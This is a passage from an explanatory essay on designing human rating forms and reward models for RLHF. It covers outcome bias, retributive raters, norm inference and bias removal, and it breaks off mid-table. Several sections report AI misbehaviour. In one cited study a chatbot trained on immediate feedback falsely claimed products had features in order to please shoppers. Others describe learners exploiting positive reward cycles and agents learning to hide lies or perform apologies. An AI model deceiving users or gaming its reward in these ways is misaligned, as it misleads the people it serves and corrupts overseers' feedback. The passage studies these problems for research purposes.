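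Sometimes the developer can't remove the outcome from the conversation. Kneer and Skoczeń tried three ways to reduce the outcome's influence in the flood story. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome produced no statistically reliable improvement. Giving people both possible endings and then telling them which one occurred cut the effect on punishment from 1.22 to 0.44. Quoting an expert who put the chance of a flood at 5% left an effect of 0.63, compared with 1.18 in the original experiment. More than half of the people who read the expert's figure still put the objective probability above 5%.

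In a second story, about a driver speeding through an intersection, the effect on punishment remained large with all three methods. For permissibility, where the effect starts out smaller, stating the risk may be enough. But the developer needs a trustworthy estimate of that risk, and may not have one for a lie to a clinic.

A developer could also show one rater the same transcript with two endings. If the rater gives −9 when nobody suffers and −12 when the lie displaces a patient in a way the agent couldn't have foreseen, the outcome accounts for 3 points. This comparison measures each rater's outcome bias as well as reducing it on average. But it also makes the purpose fairly obvious, so some raters may give matching answers to look consistent. Pairs also take longer to rate and don't show how raters would react to a single transcript. The developer could use pairs for a small sample of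 transcripts and hide the outcome in the rest.

Hiding which model acted should keep raters from holding its earlier lies against it. The support for this is indirect. If character affects judgments of wrongness more than judgments of permissibility, a model's reputation should mainly affect scores for wrongness and blame. Hiding whether the agent was a human or a machine may matter less for the first question, since the type of agent made no significant difference to judgments of wrongness in Kneer and Christen's experiment.

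The drawback is that raters can't use a model's record when they estimate future harm, though the developer could track that record separately. The transcript should still include any promises the agent has made to the people involved. Raters may also recognise a model from its writing style.

### When raters need to know what happened

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, gives a reason to show raters more about outcomes. When users rate a conversation as soon as it ends, their ratings depend on how well they expect things to go, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by misleading them. In RLHS, a model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result, and the evaluator gives feedback after seeing this. The simulation of the results doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

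In the main experiments, a chatbot that could see every feature of three products advised shoppers who couldn't. A large language model played the shoppers, simulated the outcomes and supplied the feedback, including 10,000 training comparisons for each type of advice. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' actual benefit fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a shopper needed, although neither did. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback correctly told the shopper that none of the three had it.

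Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, found out whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and rated it again. The researchers scored the benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, with a lower score if a cheaper product would also have met the requirement.

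| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot served people much worse. A developer who hid all information about outcomes would risk training that worse kind of chatbot. But raters mainly needed to know whether the television had 8K resolution, information the chatbot already had when it answered. A rater who could see the same product list could identify the false claim before anyone bought anything. These results therefore don't show that raters should see outcomes that depended on luck. Raters judging permissibility should see the facts available to the agent, and the form should hide only later events that the agent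 could not have foreseen.

Even with those facts, a rater may not see that honest advice leads to a poor choice until somebody works through the consequences. The form could collect judgments about permissibility and outcomes in separate fields. The rater would answer the permissibility question first and couldn't change that answer later. The form would then show simulated outcomes and ask how well each affected person fared.

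Showing several simulations would reduce the effect of luck. Suppose that in 8 out of 10 simulations of the clinic lie nobody suffers, while in the other 2 a sicker patient waits longer, a loss of 10 points each time. A rater who saw only one simulation might enter 0 or −10, but the average across all 10 is −2, which matches the expected harm in the original example. The wording also matters, because a rater asked for a general satisfaction score could lower it out of anger at the lie they have just read about.

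Using two separate groups of raters would offer better protection. One group would judge permissibility from the transcript and the agent's records. The other would read what happened to the patients and the clinic without learning about the false claim, so they couldn't punish the agent for it. This costs more, and the second group might miss harms that depend on the deception, such as the receptionist trusting later callers less. The first group would still need to know the foreseeable stakes, since many people think a serious enough emergency can justify a lie.

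Nobody has tested either arrangement. The RLHS experiments can't show whether simulated outcomes make human raters more punitive, because a language model supplied the training feedback and the human shoppers rated only their satisfaction.

### A separate outlet for blame

Raters may put blame into the permissibility answer if they have nowhere else to express it. Earlier research on robot training found a similar problem with encouragement. *Reinforcement learning with human teachers* reports an experiment in which untrained people taught a simulated robot by giving it rewards. They also used the rewards to guide its future actions, and they gave more positive feedback than the learning method assumed, possibly to motivate it. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, describes a remedy that Thomaz and Breazeal tried in 2008. Teachers who had a separate button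 for motivational messages put less encouragement into their evaluations, and the robot learned better as a result.

The form could include a field where raters say how much they blame the agent and what they think should happen to it. The developer would store these answers without using them for training, and would have to tell raters this in the instructions. Raters should see the field while they answer the permissibility question. If it appeared only afterwards, they might already have expressed their anger in the permissibility score.

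The form should also explain what a blank field means. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 people judge moves in the game Pac-Man, and on average they stayed silent about 30% of the time. On one game board, agents trained on feedback from people who thought silence would count as approval averaged 371 points, compared with 413 when people got open-ended instructions. A blank blame field could mean that the rater didn't blame the person, wasn't sure or didn't bother to answer.

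The analogy may fail because encouragement and blame have different aims. A rater who wants to condemn the lie may be content to write that down, but one who wants the agent to suffer may keep lowering the score used for training, thinking nothing else can hurt it. Asking about blame could also make raters angrier. In one of the studies in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, asking people to share a victim's pain made them punish accidental harm more but didn't affect how wrong they thought it was. That is mildly reassuring, but each participant gave only one of the two judgments, so the study couldn't show whether stronger feelings about punishment would affect the same person's later answer about wrongness.

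The developer could test the field by giving it to a random half of the raters. Both halves would judge the clinic lie with and without a note saying that the agent later regretted it. The agent's regret shouldn't affect whether the lie was permissible. If raters without the field scored the lie 1.5 points less permissible when the note was missing, and raters with the field scored it only 0.5 points less permissible, that would suggest that raters were using the field to record some of the blame they would otherwise have expressed in the permissibility score.

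Raters might also use the blame field to record disapproval that belongs in the training signal. If they moved 1 of the 3 points for dishonesty into that field, the model would learn a weaker constraint against lying. To detect this, the developer could show other raters the same conversation up to just before the lie, when nobody has done anything to deserve blame, and ask whether the agent may make the false claim. If these raters were stricter than those who used the blame field, some disapproval of the lie itself had probably gone into that field.

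### What consistency checks miss

Separate fields are useful only if raters answer them with some care. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two collections of human ratings used in research on RLHF. In one, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two similar prompts, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

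The less consistent half of the raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who used this filter would therefore change the values in the data as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would produce a better reward model.

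A consistently vindictive rater would pass the filter. Someone who always adds 4 points for desert will rate the clinic lie −9 today, next month and when the transcript is reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that consistency checks can't detect people who misread a criterion in the same way every time.

The filter could even give vindictive raters more influence. If two raters always rate the lie −9 and three others average −5, the overall average is −6.6. Removing two of the three milder raters for inconsistency would move the average to about −7.7. Nobody has measured whether vindictive raters are unusually consistent, but in PluriHarms the more consistent raters were harsher.

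Finding these raters requires the comparisons described earlier, which vary only the agent's remorse or luck. The developer shouldn't apply the same standard to every field. Among the people who saw both endings of the bath story, a filter that removed everyone who let the outcome affect their answer would have excluded 4% based on their permissibility answers, but 36% based on their punishment answers. Many of that 36% gave the two mothers the same permissibility score, so their judgments about constraints would be worth keeping.

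Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing raters and using a statistical method called differential item functioning analysis. Developers could use this method to find raters who agree with others about most transcripts but differ sharply on one type, such as those in which the agent shows no remorse. Interviews could then reveal why. If, for example, a rater read "permissible" as "should go unpunished", the developer should rewrite the question before discarding the rater.

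## Inferring the norm behind penalties already collected

A better rating form can't correct the ratings developers already have, and collecting those again would be expensive. Most are choices between two outputs, made by people who may have been enforcing a rule, estimating harm or retaliating. Research in machine learning and psychology suggests that a developer could learn to discount penalties from spiteful raters. It is much harder to remove the 4 points for desert from the penalties of a rater who punishes only real wrongs.

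### One reward model for mixed motives

A rater's unrecorded motive is hidden context, the term Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use in *Distributional Preference Learning* for information that affects the feedback but never reaches the reward model. They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks outputs by Borda count. An output's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to another output, averaged over the other outputs.

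Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Once training has minimised the loss, the share of comparisons that the reward model expects an output to win equals the share it actually wins:

BC(a) = average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b))

The right-hand side rises with r(a), so an output with a higher Borda count also has a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each output any score. Neither condition holds in practice, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

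Suppose that 60% of raters score the clinic lie at −5, for harm and dishonesty, while the other 40% subtract another 4 points as deserved punishment and score it at −9. All the raters agree about three other outputs, and always choose the output they score higher.

| Output | Score from 60% of raters | Score from 40% of raters | Average score | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
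| Lies to the clinic | −5 | −9 | −6.6 | 0.40 |
| Books nothing | −7 | −7 | −7 | 0.47 |
| Books nothing and is rude | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0.13 |

Most raters prefer the lie to booking nothing, and the lie has the higher average score. The reward model still ranks the lie below booking nothing, because the 40% also prefer the rude output to the lie. If the developer excluded the rude output from the data, the Borda count would be 0.30 for the lie and 0.20 for booking nothing, so the order would reverse without any rater changing their mind.

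Many developers replace the split votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks outputs by the number of pairwise contests they win. The lie would then come second with two wins, ahead of booking nothing, which has one. How much the retributive minority affects the model therefore depends on technical decisions unrelated to retribution.

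How strongly the 40% feel matters less. If they scored the lie at −90, its average score would fall to −39, but its Borda count would stay at 0.40. Mixing the two groups also does no harm to the ranking where both make the same choice. Everyone prefers the honest booking to the lie, for example, and the reward model preserves the order of such consistent pairs, by a lemma in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026).

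Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single score. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness. In one version of the method, the outputs explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method thus detected that the data mixed two standards, even though it had no labels showing which comparison used which.

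It doesn't identify the standards, however, and one way of using it could make retribution worse. The researchers gave each output a score from near the bottom of its score distribution, which made the reward model more cautious. It preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 13% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. In the clinic lie example, the same technique would adopt the score of the harshest raters, who are the retributive ones.

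### What repeated labels add

The 60–40 split has other possible explanations. Perhaps every rater is unsure and picks the lie 60% of the time, or perhaps some have no preference and choose at random because the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish these cases, however many there are. Letting raters abstain reveals how many have no preference. Asking the same rater twice reveals how much of the disagreement is stable:

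(disagreement between two raters) − (disagreement between one rater's two answers) = τ / 2

Here τ measures persistent differences between raters. In the clinic example, two randomly chosen raters disagree 48% of the time when comparing the lie with booking nothing. If each rater always gives the same answer, τ is 0.96. If all raters are equally unsure, the same rater answering twice also gives different answers 48% of the time, and τ is 0.

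A developer whose archive includes rater identifiers and some repeated questions could estimate τ. But a high τ wouldn't show that the 40% are retributive, because raters who hold an absolute constraint against lying would also choose to book nothing every time. Saravanan and colleagues make no claim about why people differ, and they tested their results only on synthetic data.

Methods that divide raters into groups have the same limitation. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes several hidden subpopulations, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward function, and lets their weights depend on the prompt. It might recover the two groups in the example, but the developer would still have to work out why one of them dislikes the lie so much.

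### Scores as messages

A developer who wants to interpret a penalty needs some idea of what raters use penalties for. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compare two kinds of learner that a teacher might have in mind. A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as something to collect. It values an action a in situation s by the feedback f it gets now plus the most it can expect to get later:

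Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max over π of E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later feedback. The learner picks whichever action has the highest Q.

An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the policy π* that the teacher wants it to follow. After a history h of actions and feedback, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

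P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ᵢ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

The learner then adds up, for each action, the probabilities of all the policies that recommend it, and picks the action most likely to be correct. In the simplest version, the learner expects rewards for correct actions and punishments for incorrect ones.

The two learners can respond very differently to the same feedback. In the experiments, people taught a virtual dog to walk along a path from the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid to a house at the top right, without entering the garden. They gave feedback from −1, a mild electric shock, to 1, a few treats. Suppose a teacher gives 1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. If the dog takes three steps along the path, two through the garden and one back out to the start, it earns 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. An action-signalling dog learns the route from this feedback, but a reward-maximising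 dog can keep repeating this loop and never enter the house. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle.

When people judged isolated steps, 36 of 39 gave feedback that created at least one positive reward cycle. The loop just described earned an average of 1.20. In a later experiment, the dog was programmed to improve regardless of what people did, and the loop still earned 0.67 at the end. After a longer run of perfect performance, the average fell to 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero, although people continued to reward the correct steps.

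Three further experiments, each with 180 people, used learners that responded to feedback. Participants could teach action-signalling learners the whole task. Reward-maximising learners mostly stayed on the path but often failed to enter the house, and participants didn't cut the rewards the learners were exploiting. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child.

Booking agents could exploit raters in the same way. If raters gave −1 for a false claim and +2 for admitting it, an agent that maximised its total score could raise that score by repeatedly lying and confessing. Agents have fewer chances to do this when developers collect judgments of whole responses. But if raters intend their scores as messages, it makes sense to ask what standard they meant to convey.

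That standard may be a constraint. Of the 39 people who judged isolated steps, 16 gave feedback that mostly reflected whether the dog was allowed to be where it was. They rewarded it for walking onto a path tile even if it was going the wrong way, which is more like judging what is allowed than what would be best.

A wish to communicate doesn't rule out retribution, since people also paid for punishments that the wrongdoer would never discover. Punishments can also communicate different things. *Undoing harm* (Mott and Solomon, 2025) distinguishes person-oriented punishment, which aims to harm the recipient, from action-oriented punishment, which aims to undo what the recipient did. In three studies, people expected action-oriented punishment to do more to improve the recipient's behaviour. Their predictions depended on which kind the recipient thought it was, even when the recipient was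 mistaken.

A −9 without a comment could come from a rater who wanted repair or from one who wanted something closer to person-oriented punishment. Some archives include comments or corrections alongside scores, and these might show which the rater wanted. For example, a rater who writes that the agent should tell the clinic the truth and release the slot is asking for repair, while one who writes that the agent should lose all its points is asking for something closer to punishment.

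### Inferring wrongness and motive together

In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) model how an observer interprets a penalty. They build on research by Sarin and colleagues, among others, on punishment as a way to communicate norms. Their method, inverse planning, infers a person's beliefs and motives by finding the ones that best explain the person's choice. An observer who sees an authority punish someone can conclude that the act was wrong, that the authority is biased, or some of both.

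In the model, the observer assumes that the authority gives each possible response p a total utility:

U(p) = α_target · U_target(p) + α₀ · α_justice · U_justice(p) + α₁ · α_self · U_self(p)

U_target is the effect of the response on the person punished. It is zero if the authority does nothing and becomes more negative as the punishment gets more severe. U_self is how much the response directly harms or benefits the authority. The α terms with names are motives. A negative α_target means that the authority wants to hurt the person, and a positive one means that it wants to protect them. α_justice measures how much the authority cares about proportion. α₀ and α₁ are constants.

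Proportion depends on how harsh the response is, given how wrong the act was:

harshness(p) = η_w · wrongness − η_t · U_target(p) + h₀

Because U_target is never positive, a positive η_t makes more painful punishments harsher. The same punishment should seem less harsh when the act was worse, so η_w has to be negative. U_justice equals the harshness when the harshness is zero or below, and −γ times the harshness when it is above zero. Here γ is a constant weight on excessive punishment, not a discount rate. U_justice is therefore highest for a proportionate response and falls if the response is too lenient or too severe.

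The authority usually picks the response with the highest utility but sometimes makes another choice:

P(p) ∝ exp(β · U(p))

A larger β makes choosing the best option more likely. With only two options, the probability of choosing A reduces to σ(β(U(A) − U(B))), which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula.

The table below uses invented numbers. No punishment, mild punishment and harsh punishment harm the target by 0, 0.5 and 1, and the authority neither gains nor loses from any of them. β is 5, η_w is −1, h₀ is 0 and the other constants are 1. The fair authority has α_justice = 1 and α_target = 0, and the biased authority has α_justice = 0.5 and α_target = −0.5.

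| Authority | Wrongness of the act | No punishment | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0 | 92% | 8% | Under 1% |
| Fair | 0.6 | 6% | 77% | 17% |
| Biased | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Biased | 0.6 | 3% | 37% | 60% |

The fair authority is about 28 times as likely to punish harshly when the act is somewhat wrong as when it is harmless. For the biased authority, the ratio is less than 2, so its harsh punishments are weak evidence that the act was wrong.

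The observer starts with beliefs about the wrongness of the act and the authority's motives, and updates them all at once:

P(wrongness, motives | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, motives) × P(wrongness, motives)

### How well the model predicts people's inferences

To control what participants believed beforehand, Radkani and colleagues invented societies with unfamiliar acts and punishments. In one, an authority called Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated how wrong the act was, how much the authority cared about justice, and how biased and selfish the authority was. They then rated all four again for each possible response.

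The first study had 358 participants and varied what they knew about the act or about the authority's concern for justice. When participants knew the authority cared about justice, punishment raised their ratings of an unfamiliar act's wrongness by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale more than doing nothing did. The effect was about 0.6 points smaller when they knew the authority didn't care much about justice. Punishing an act made the authority seem more just if participants already knew the act was seriously harmful, but less just and strongly biased if they knew it was harmless.

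The second study, with 535 people, varied whether the authority was the target's ally or competitor. People learned more about the act from an ally's punishment, because an ally had a reason to be lenient. The third study, with 361 people, varied whether punishing harmed or benefited the authority.

The researchers tested the model on data they hadn't used to fit it. For the first study, they fitted it to five of the six scenarios and predicted the sixth, leaving out each scenario in turn. They then used the first study's settings to predict the results of the other two studies. The control models were regressions that predicted each judgment separately, either from the harm to the target alone or from that harm and the consequences for the authority. The table gives correlations between predicted and actual changes in belief.

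| Judgment | Inverse planning, first study | Inverse planning, later studies | Control using harm to target, later studies | Control using both, later studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Concern for justice | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bias | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Selfishness | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The figure for selfishness in the first study is low partly because the authority gave up nothing by punishing. The correlations also use averages across participants, so they don't show how well the model predicts one person's inferences.

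More importantly for a developer, the model predicts what observers *believe* about a punisher. The authorities were fictional, so nobody could check whether these beliefs were true. A developer who used the model to interpret ratings would rely on people's ordinary theory of why others punish, which may be wrong about raters.

A fourth study suggests that people who start with different beliefs about an act don't always come to agree after seeing more penalties. One group of participants believed that daxing was harmful and another that it was harmless. After watching the authority punish it harshly four times, the groups still differed by 2 points on how wrong it was, and they had come to differ by about 1.7 points in their views of the authority. Similarly, two developers with different assumptions about the clinic lie could read the same archive and draw opposite conclusions about the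 raters.

### One harsh penalty for the clinic lie

Applying this model to people who rate AI outputs is a proposal, and nobody has tested it on a training pipeline. A simplified version shows how it might work. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the clinic lie is wrong. Fair raters punish it harshly with probability 0.8 if it is wrong and 0.05 if it isn't. Vindictive raters punish harshly with probability 0.7 in either case. If 20% of raters are vindictive, the probability of a harsh penalty is

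- 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78 if the lie is wrong
- 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.18 if it isn't

After one harsh penalty, the probability that the lie is wrong rises to 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.18), or about 0.81. If 80% of raters are vindictive, it rises only to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.57), or about 0.56.

The same penalty changes the developer's view of the rater. If 20% of raters are vindictive, the probability that this one is rises from 0.20 to 0.29. Suppose the developer then learns that the clinic had invited agents to tick "urgent", so the act wasn't wrong. Because the rater still penalised it harshly, the probability that they are vindictive rises to 0.78.

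In practice, the developer wouldn't know how many raters are vindictive or how often they punish. If 72% of a large group penalise the lie harshly, the lie could be wrong and 80% of the group vindictive. The lie could also be harmless, if 79% of the group are vindictive and punish harshly with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7. More ratings of the same transcript wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

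Ratings of transcripts in which the agent clearly did nothing wrong would help identify vindictive raters. A fair rater would punish two such transcripts harshly with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and a vindictive rater with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If a rater punishes both harshly, the probability that the rater is vindictive rises from 0.20 to 0.98. The developer could then give less weight to that rater's penalty for the clinic lie.

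An earlier experiment suggests that people make a similar adjustment. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in a paper also called *What people learn from punishment*, found that participants were more likely to say they didn't know how wrong an act was if the authority who responded to it was known not to care about justice.

Real ratings also differ from Paji's punishments in ways that the developer would have to model. A rater's direct gains and losses might come from a bonus for agreeing with other raters, or from finishing quickly. Since a low score may not hurt an AI agent at all, the developer would have to treat the harm the rater imagines as the harm to the target. An archive of pairwise choices also doesn't record how severe each penalty was.

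### Why desert stays hidden

The vindictive raters in this example are easy to detect because they punish harmless acts. A retributivist with a sense of proportion wouldn't do that. Such a rater might penalise the clinic lie harshly with probability 0.8, believing that the agent deserves it, and an innocent act with probability 0.05. A rater who sincerely applies a constraint would penalise these acts with the same probabilities. Bayes' rule compares explanations by how well they predict the data, so if two explanations predict every penalty equally well, no number of ratings will change the developer's beliefs about which is true.

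Radkani and colleagues' model uses a single term, U_justice, for several reasons someone may value proportionate punishment: as retribution, as a way to restore social balance or as an efficient deterrent. Radkani and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future models could separate justice from deterrence. The current model would help a developer discount bias and spite, but it would treat a deserved penalty as a sign of good judgment.

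To isolate desert, the developer needs cases where the explanations predict different penalties, such as the earlier pair of transcripts with and without a private note of regret. Suppose regret leaves the constraint rater's probability of a harsh penalty at 0.8 but lowers the retributivist's to 0.5. A rater sees ten transcripts with regret and punishes five harshly. A retributivist is about nine times as likely as a constraint rater to produce this record, so if the developer began with even odds, the probability that the rater is retributive is now about 0.90.

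Archives rarely contain such clean contrasts. In ordinary transcripts, an agent that expresses regret has often also told the clinic, which may have prevented the harm. Its lies may also have been less serious. A developer would probably have to collect a small set of new ratings designed for the purpose, from the same raters if possible, and use them to interpret the old ones. The developer can't test raters who have left.

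### From penalties to rules

An estimate of how wrong an act was doesn't identify the rule it broke. A high estimate for the clinic lie could reflect a ban on all false claims, or only on those that might displace a sicker patient. Researchers working on Bayesian norm learning try to infer the rule.

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) examines how people distinguish a norm from somebody's personal wishes. In one story, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table. If Casey asks Bailey to return it, Casey might be enforcing a norm or might simply want the tray moved. In the model, each person has their own desires but a norm applies to everyone, so evidence from several people can reveal the norm. As the model predicts, people who judged the story after Bailey had left the tray were less confident that there was a norm than a separate group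 who judged it beforehand, and they were more confident again if Casey objected.

Including both norms and desires usually improved the predictions. For a similar story about littering, the best model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with participants' judgments, compared with 0.77 for a model with only desires and 0.46 for one with only norms. The results for the tray story were less clear, because the model with only desires matched one of the three models that included both.

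A developer could give more weight to what raters have in common than to one person's dislikes. This would help remove idiosyncratic penalties, but it might not remove retributive ones, because raters may also share the feeling that liars deserve to suffer.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that infer norms by watching others. They write each norm as a function that returns 1 if a history of behaviour violates it and 0 if it complies. A prohibition names a kind of action and a forbidden result. An obligation names a trigger, a required result and a deadline. After seeing what the others do, an agent updates its belief in each set of norms N:

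P(N | new actions) ∝ P(new actions | N) × P(N)

In a simulated world of orchards and a polluted river, the agents learned norms about property, harvesting and cleaning. They needed orders of magnitude less experience than earlier systems that learned norms from sanctions by trial and error.

For the clinic, a prohibition could express the earlier ban on messages that get a slot by contradicting the agent's own records, and an obligation might require an agent that has sent such a message to correct it within the next two. A developer can read and dispute rules like these, which is difficult with a reward model's scores. The rules also define only what counts as a violation, not what the violator deserves. The question of desert would return if the developer used the size of raters' penalties to decide how heavily to penalize each violation.

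Oldenburg and Tan's agents learn from what others do, not from scores. To use the method on an archive of ratings, a developer would have to replace the probability of an action with the probability that a rater with certain motives would penalise it. The resulting model could then compare a ban on all false claims with a ban on only harmful ones, because the two rules predict different penalties for lies that couldn't have hurt anyone. It would distinguish a constraint from a concern about harm, but not from proportionate retribution.

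Nobody has built this combination, and real ratings don't include the raters' true motives, so it can't be checked against them. Nowak (2026) had the same problem in *AllotNet*, which models how people allocate humanitarian aid. Nowak generated 104 million synthetic responses from hidden moral types and tested whether the model could recover the types. Its grouping scored 0.67 for agreement with the true types, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real data.

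A developer could run the same kind of test with synthetic raters who apply constraints, act out of spite or punish in proportion to desert. If the inference method confused the retributive raters with the constraint raters, the developer could add contrasting cases to the synthetic data until the method could distinguish the two groups. The developer could then roughly estimate how many such cases to collect from real raters, provided that real raters behave somewhat like the synthetic ones.

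## Training on constraints without training on desert

A developer who can't identify the retributive raters may still be able to stop their feedback from teaching retribution. Some judgments of desert reflected in the scores have no effect on training, and some only give a constraint more weight. The rest can teach the model to hide its lies or to grovel. The main remedy for these is to give the constraint its own training signal.

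### When desert changes what the model learns

Suppose a rater's score for an output x is

r(x) = −h(x) − c(x) − d(x),

where h, c and d are the deductions for expected harm, a broken constraint and desert. Bradley–Terry training uses only the difference between two scores:

r(A) − r(B) = [h(B) − h(A)] + [c(B) − c(A)] + [d(B) − d(A)]

The last bracket is zero if the rater marks both outputs down by the same amount for desert, for example when both follow the same earlier lie. The reward model then learns exactly what it would have learned from a calm rater.

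Desert may instead grow in proportion to wrongness, so that d(x) = k × c(x). The clinic lie loses 3 points for dishonesty and 4 for desert, so k is 4/3 and the total penalty is (1 + k) × 3 = 7. A rater who subtracted 7 points for dishonesty alone, with no wish to punish, would produce the same data. The extra weight doesn't change the order of outputs that differ only in how badly they break the constraint, but it does change how much the constraint counts against harm. This is why desert could reverse the earlier comparison between the lie and booking nothing. If the data record which outputs contain a breach, the developer can fix this by deciding how much a breach should count against harm, without knowing anyone's motives.

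The damage comes from judgments of desert that depend on something other than how wrong the act was. Suppose an agent lies to get a patient an appointment slot, and we compare two outputs that follow the lie, only one of which tells the patient how the agent got the slot. A rater who skimmed the booking step learns of the lie only from that output and deducts 7 points from it. The reward model then gives the silent output a probability of σ(7), or about 0.999, of being preferred. Deducting only the 3 points for dishonesty would still give 0.95, so even a legitimate penalty can train agents to conceal lies if raters apply it only to those that admit them.

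Tone can have a similar effect. If two outputs both admit the lie but one apologises at length, a rater might deduct 4 points for desert from the plain admission and only 1 from the apologetic one. The apologetic output would then win about 95% of comparisons, and the model would learn to sound sorry whether or not it lied less.

Luck does less harm when it is spread randomly across the training data. If one lie in ten displaces a sicker patient whom the agent couldn't have foreseen, and raters deduct 3 more points for those lies, the average penalty rises by only 0.3. But if most of those cases came from one town, the reward model might learn that lying to clinics elsewhere carries a smaller penalty.

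Nobody has measured these effects in retributive raters, but research on expressions of doubt shows that reward models learn preferences about tone. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters also disfavoured hedging, but they did not favour confident wording. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent reward models. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. A dislike of hedging need not be retributive, but penalising a model for admitting doubt gives it a similar incentive to hide it.

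### Removing a term from a trained reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove such preferences after training. They recorded the reward model's internal activations, a long list of numbers h, for answers with and without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then subtracted whatever part of each new activation pointed that way:

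h_new = h − (p · h) p

This greatly reduced the bias against hedging. Afterwards, the models preferred direct answers when they had originally ranked the correct answer first, and preferred hedged answers when they had not.

A developer could build a similar direction for remorse from pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether the agent apologises. The choice of pairs would affect whether removing the direction also removes the constraint against lying. In a simplified example, the activation has two numbers, one for dishonesty and one for lack of remorse, and the clinic lie is (3, 4). The apology pairs would give the direction (0, 1), and removing it leaves (3, 0), so the reward model can still penalise the dishonesty. If the developer instead contrasted transcripts that raters punished harshly with ones they didn't punish, the direction might be (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way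 as the lie. Removing it leaves (0, 0), and the reward model no longer penalises the lie.

*BiasReducer* (2026) describes a related method that edits only the final weights, which turn the activations into a score. Its targets include length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Fein and colleagues found that their method worked for length, hedging and the order of answers, but not for sycophancy. They suggest that features such as sycophancy are entangled with signs of quality, so removing one direction tends to shift the bias elsewhere. An apology may be simple enough to remove, but everything a reward model has learned about what wrongdoers deserve is probably more like sycophancy.

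### Labels that name the broken rule

A developer collecting new data can keep some judgments of desert out of the labels. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, DROPJ, on a simulated racing car.

In DROPJ, a neural network first learns to simulate the track from recordings of earlier drives. A person then drives in this simulation for a few minutes, sometimes badly on purpose. Next, the person judges pairs of short clips from those drives, and a reward model learns from these judgments. Finally, the car plans its route by simulating many sequences of actions and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward.

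In DROPJ, the person judging a pair of clips first marks each one as safe or unsafe, where unsafe means the car touches the grass or kerb. They say which clip they prefer only if they marked both safe. Their answers determine a label μ, the probability the reward model should give to the first clip winning.

| First clip | Second clip | Preferred clip | Label μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 |
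| Unsafe | Safe | Not asked | 0 |
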